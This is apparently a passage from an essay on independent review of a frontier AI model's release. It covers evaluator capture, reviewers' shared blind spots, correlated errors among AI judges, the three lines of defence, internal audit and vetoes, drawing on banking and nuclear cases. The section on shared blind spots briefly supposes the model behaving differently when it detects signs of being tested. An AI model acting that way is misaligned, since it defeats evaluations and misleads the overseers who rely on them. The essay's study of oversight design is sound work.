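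### How reviewers lose their independence

An evaluator can lose her independence without anyone bribing or threatening her. She may hope to work for the lab later, or her organisation may need to be invited back. After a few months of lunches with Heron's engineers, she may also come to like them and see the deadline as they do. People who study regulators call it capture when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those she is supposed to check.

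*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies weaknesses in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a lab this year to get access next year. These gaps matter here because Transluce is using AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

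People move between outside review organizations and labs. Balesni helped found Apollo in 2023 before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI later fired him, which shows that such a move doesn't always make someone compliant.

Other industries have had reviewers on the premises for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed so much. Staff told him that bank supervisors had deferred to the banks, and one said that capture set in within three weeks. In 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades, roughly 110 government examiners were working inside the bank. The *New York Times* reported that none of them was assigned to the unit that made the trades. Where the examiners were looking mattered more than how many there were, which is also the point of Apollo's complaint.

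The best evidence on payment comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

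Because the researchers changed all this at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than a model's intentions. But the experiment suggests that Transluce solves only part of the problem by refusing OpenAI's money. OpenAI still chose Transluce, approved its staff and will decide whether to invite it back. A central fund that collected fees from every lab and assigned the evaluators would remove more of the pressure.

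Rotating reviewers limits the friendships and habits that could weaken their independence. America's nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at each power plant and moves them on after at most seven years. American law makes the partner in charge of a company's audit step down after five. But new reviewers know less about the place they are reviewing. In *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that companies' accounts tended to be more reliable, if anything, when the same firm had audited them for longer. An evaluator who has spent only six weeks at a lab has had little time to make friends, but she may have spent half of that time learning how the lab works. Evaluators' terms could be staggered, with one evaluator replaced each year, to keep some experience on the team.

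Even rotation and a government salary don't guarantee reviewers' independence. In 2001, the US nuclear regulator's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator had resident inspectors at the plant throughout. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money contributed heavily to the delay.

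Publication rights also help, because they let outsiders judge a report for themselves. A captured evaluator finds it harder to write a soft report if readers can see which of her requests the lab refused and what she concluded despite those refusals. But the right to publish helps less if she could lose the next invitation by using it. A lab could reduce that fear by contracting for several assessments in advance, so that it could not cancel the second over a harsh first report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment early in 2027, but they have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the next.

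## Do more points of challenge make the decision safer?

A lab that can't decide which critics to trust could use all of them. Heron's team could hold a pre-mortem before training, a colleague could write a dissent report during training, and in launch week an outsider could review the case for release. Each would miss some flaws that the others might catch, but the extra reviews help less if the critics tend to miss the same flaws.

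### Three reviews with a shared blind spot

Suppose each of three reviews catches 60% of Heron's serious flaws, and a flaw that one review misses is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Then 6.4% of flaws (0.4³) get past all three, so together the reviews catch 93.6%.

Now suppose that all three reviews miss the same quarter of the flaws, and that each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each review still catches 60% of all flaws (0.75 × 0.8), so someone who judged the reviews one at a time would notice no difference. But together they catch only 74.4% (0.75 × (1 − 0.2³)), and four times as many flaws get through as if the reviews were fully independent.

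| Number of reviews | Flaws caught if the reviews are independent | Flaws caught if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 75% |

With the blind spot, the third review adds only 2.4 percentage points, and no number of further reviews of the same kind can find more than 75% of the flaws. A weaker third reviewer without the blind spot would add more. One who caught only 40% of flaws, both inside the blind spot and outside it, would raise the total to 83.2%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about technical safeguards. Ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one, so researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances.

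Heron's reviewers could easily share a blind spot. They may all work from the same test results, which will mislead everyone if a test measures the wrong thing or if Heron behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. They may also use the same threat model, a list of who might cause harm with Heron and how, and nobody will look for a danger missing from the list. Hiring reviewers from three separate organisations solves neither problem if they all rely on the same test results and threat model.

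### How independent are AI reviewers?

AI models could give a lab dozens of extra reviews at little expense, but those reviews may share the same errors. Researchers have measured how independent such reviewers are, which is much harder to do for a committee of executives. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of those 51, the models saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

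A standard formula converts a panel like this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the study, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.391).

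Using models from different companies helps to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among the most accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. People may therefore come to rely on AI reviewers as those reviewers become more likely to miss the same things.

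Human reviewers can have the same problem. If three people each ask the same model to summarise Heron's 400 pages of test results, they all miss whatever the model leaves out.

### When each reviewer counts on the others

Reviewers may also pay less attention because they know others are checking. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: a single fault may defeat every layer of protection, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan also cautions, in a passage quoted on fs.blog, that independence "in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

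All three could happen to Heron. The launch-week reviewer might skim the section on monitoring because the risk team had already approved it, and the risk team might have approved it quickly because an outsider would check it later. Heron's developers might try a riskier training method because three reviews were still to come.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with others. People who shared the job could reduce their effort enough to cancel the benefit of having more people watching. But when they expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as people who were alone, and teams did better than individuals. A lab could give reviewers similar feedback by recording what each one examined and later telling them what they missed. Planting flaws in a practice safety case would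 provide that feedback sooner.

Three reviewers would do worse than one only if each became much less careful. Each reviewer's success rate would have to fall from 60% to about 26% if their reviews are independent, or to about 31% with the shared blind spot. But people do sometimes sign things they haven't read, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod's safety case.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three reasons behind Sagan's warning. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested other ways extra guards could backfire, for instance by making guards feel less valued, and thought there was some evidence of this at American plants. But he argued that these risks showed only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

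Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that an earlier article in the journal *Risk Analysis* had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that share an outside cause from cases where one failure causes another. This matters to a lab because the remedies differ. If Heron's reviewers all trusted the same misleading test, the lab needs other evidence. If the last reviewer relaxed because everyone before her had approved, the lab could show her the earlier reviewers' evidence but withhold their verdicts until she has written her own.

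If a lab uses the same critic at every stage, she may end up reviewing her own ideas. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards warned in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that compliance staff who help to develop a product may find it harder to control it independently later. Suppose a critic says at Heron's planning meeting that the monitoring system should check every session within an hour, and the lab agrees. If she also reviews the system in launch week, she will be judging her own idea. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, raise the same worry about auditors who come from a lab's safety teams and review controls they recently helped to design. They suggest a waiting period before such auditors review those controls. The early critic still knows what the lab promised, so she could brief a different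 final reviewer, who would decide whether to sign off.

### Dividing the work into three lines

Banks and many other companies try to avoid these problems by giving different people different parts of the job, usually under a scheme called the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could adopt it. The table applies the scheme to Heron.

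| Line | Who | What they do | When they would speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and the managers above them | Build Heron and manage its risks | From the first plan onwards |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Advise the builders, and check and challenge how they manage risk | Throughout, and at each gate |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check the work of both other groups and report to the board | On a schedule, and after incidents |

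Unlike the builders and the risk staff, the auditors are not part of management. This matters because a board's outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them.

Internal audit adds more than another late review of Heron, because the auditors might check whether the training team answered every dissent report or whether anyone quietly waived a stopping condition. Schuett would also let them bring in a red team before or after a release. He notes a complaint from other industries that internal auditors step in too late and sometimes side with management. But a finding that comes too late for Heron can still help the lab improve its review of the next model.

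The second line is harder to staff. Schuett advises AI companies against giving this role to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Yet safety researchers are often the only people outside the project who understand a model well enough to challenge its builders. OpenAI fills its Safety Advisory Group with its own safety leaders. A lab that followed Schuett's advice strictly might end up with independent challengers whom the model's builders could easily mislead.

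### The record in banking

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made unauthorised bets for more than a year before the bank found out in 2008. Back-office and risk-control staff noticed irregularities and questioned him several times, but he lied and nobody pressed him hard enough. Arndorfer and Minto add that second-line staff tend to be paid less and have less experience than the people they check. Those who work closely with risk-takers may also gradually adopt their views.

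Auditors at the Swiss bank UBS reviewed the desk that traded derivatives based on American mortgages and found weak controls, but they took months to finish their report. The desk's losses nearly brought the bank down.

PCBS concluded that the three lines had failed partly because banks blurred them and partly because the staff who earned the revenue outranked everyone who was supposed to restrain them. Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* quotes the commission as saying that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", so it wanted banks to assign each important responsibility to a named senior person.

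Scandals are as biased a sample here as in intelligence work, but better evidence is scarce. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they used the three lines, but Schuett could not find a good study of whether using them reduces risk.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of external auditors and government supervisors. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 suggests that adding lines is not enough. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed, three times the average for similar banks, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. The Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify.

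There is some evidence that authority helps. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how important the chief risk officer was within the organisation. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their shares fell less on their worst days. But cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the pattern, though they admit the two explanations are very hard to separate.

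### Internal audit at AI companies

In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that the leading AI companies had adopted the three lines of defense, though the big technology companies did have internal auditors. Labs have since gained a reason to consider something similar, because the EU Code of Practice requires whoever checks a signatory's risk management to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

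Gomez and colleagues examine how internal auditors could do this. They could audit Heron itself, for instance by checking whether its tests reflect how it really behaves. This gives the most direct evidence but delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest. They could audit the systems around Heron, such as monitoring and access controls, which change more slowly. Or they could audit how the lab makes decisions, which takes the least effort but can miss what is happening in practice. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, yet it failed to patch known flaws, and hackers exploited them.

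Companies' published frameworks are vague about much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework no credit for having people who challenge management on risk, because the framework doesn't mention any. It gave half credit for internal audit, because the framework doesn't make clear whether the auditors test the controls or only check that staff follow the procedure.

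### What repeated review does to the calendar

Gomez and colleagues suggest "rapid" audits of six to eight weeks for urgent problems. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. In 2026 OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. A rapid audit that began on the day of the first launch could have ended after the second.

More frequent audits also take time from the people who run the safeguards, because they have to give interviews, find documents and report on repairs. Auditors call the result assurance fatigue. An engineer who has explained Heron's monitoring system to four sets of reviewers will probably give the fifth less detail.

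A review is worthwhile only if it prevents more damage than its delay causes. Suppose again that Heron has a 20% chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 units of damage, that the lab fixes every flaw a reviewer finds, and that the fixes have no downside. Each review delays Heron by ten days, and each day of delay does 0.1 units of damage, so a review has to prevent more than 1 unit. With the shared blind spot, the first review prevents 12 units, the second 2.4 and the third 0.48, so only the first two are worthwhile. If the reviews were independent, the third would prevent 1.92 units and would be worthwhile too.

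A lab therefore needs to know how much its reviewers overlap before it adds another. Comparing the flaws they report will show whether they find the same things, but not which flaws they all miss. The lab can detect those better by planting flaws for reviewers to find and by checking whether later incidents involved flaws they missed.

Some reviews need not delay a launch. Auditors could examine the monitoring system between launches, and their findings would apply to several models, provided the lab checked that nothing important had changed. That condition can be hard to meet. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which the AI carried out most of the operation, so an annual audit plan written that summer would have been out of date before winter.

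### Fewer gates with stronger powers

A lab with limited time could hold one review whose findings are hard to ignore instead of several that only advise. In the earlier invented figures, the lab acted on 40% of late findings without a veto and 90% with one. At that rate, one reviewer who catches 60% of flaws and has a veto would get 54% of all flaws fixed.

Three advisory reviewers with the shared blind spot would find 74.4% of the flaws. If the lab gives them all the same answer about any given flaw, it fixes only about 30% of the flaws. If each reviewer who finds a flaw has a separate 40% chance of persuading the lab, the figure rises to 51%. The true figure is probably closer to 30%, because managers who have rejected an objection once have a reason to reject it again, as the CIA did over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

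Giving all three reviewers a veto would also block many sound models. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound model in four, and their mistakes are unrelated, 58% of sound models would fail at least one review (1 − 0.75³). Executives would soon look for ways round the reviews, and might get used to granting waivers, as NASA did with its launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings. A lab that adds reviews therefore has to give each one less power.

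That is a reason to save vetoes for the few steps that can do serious harm or that the lab can't reverse. Employees could still object at any other time, since an objection delays Heron only if someone decides it should.

A single powerful reviewer may be wrong or may have become too friendly with the lab. A second reviewer at the same gate would help, particularly if she used different evidence. Suppose one reviewer has the usual blind spot and catches 60% of flaws, while the other catches 40% of every kind of flaw. Together they would find 76%, slightly more than the three similar reviewers. If they worked at the same time, Heron would wait ten days instead of thirty.
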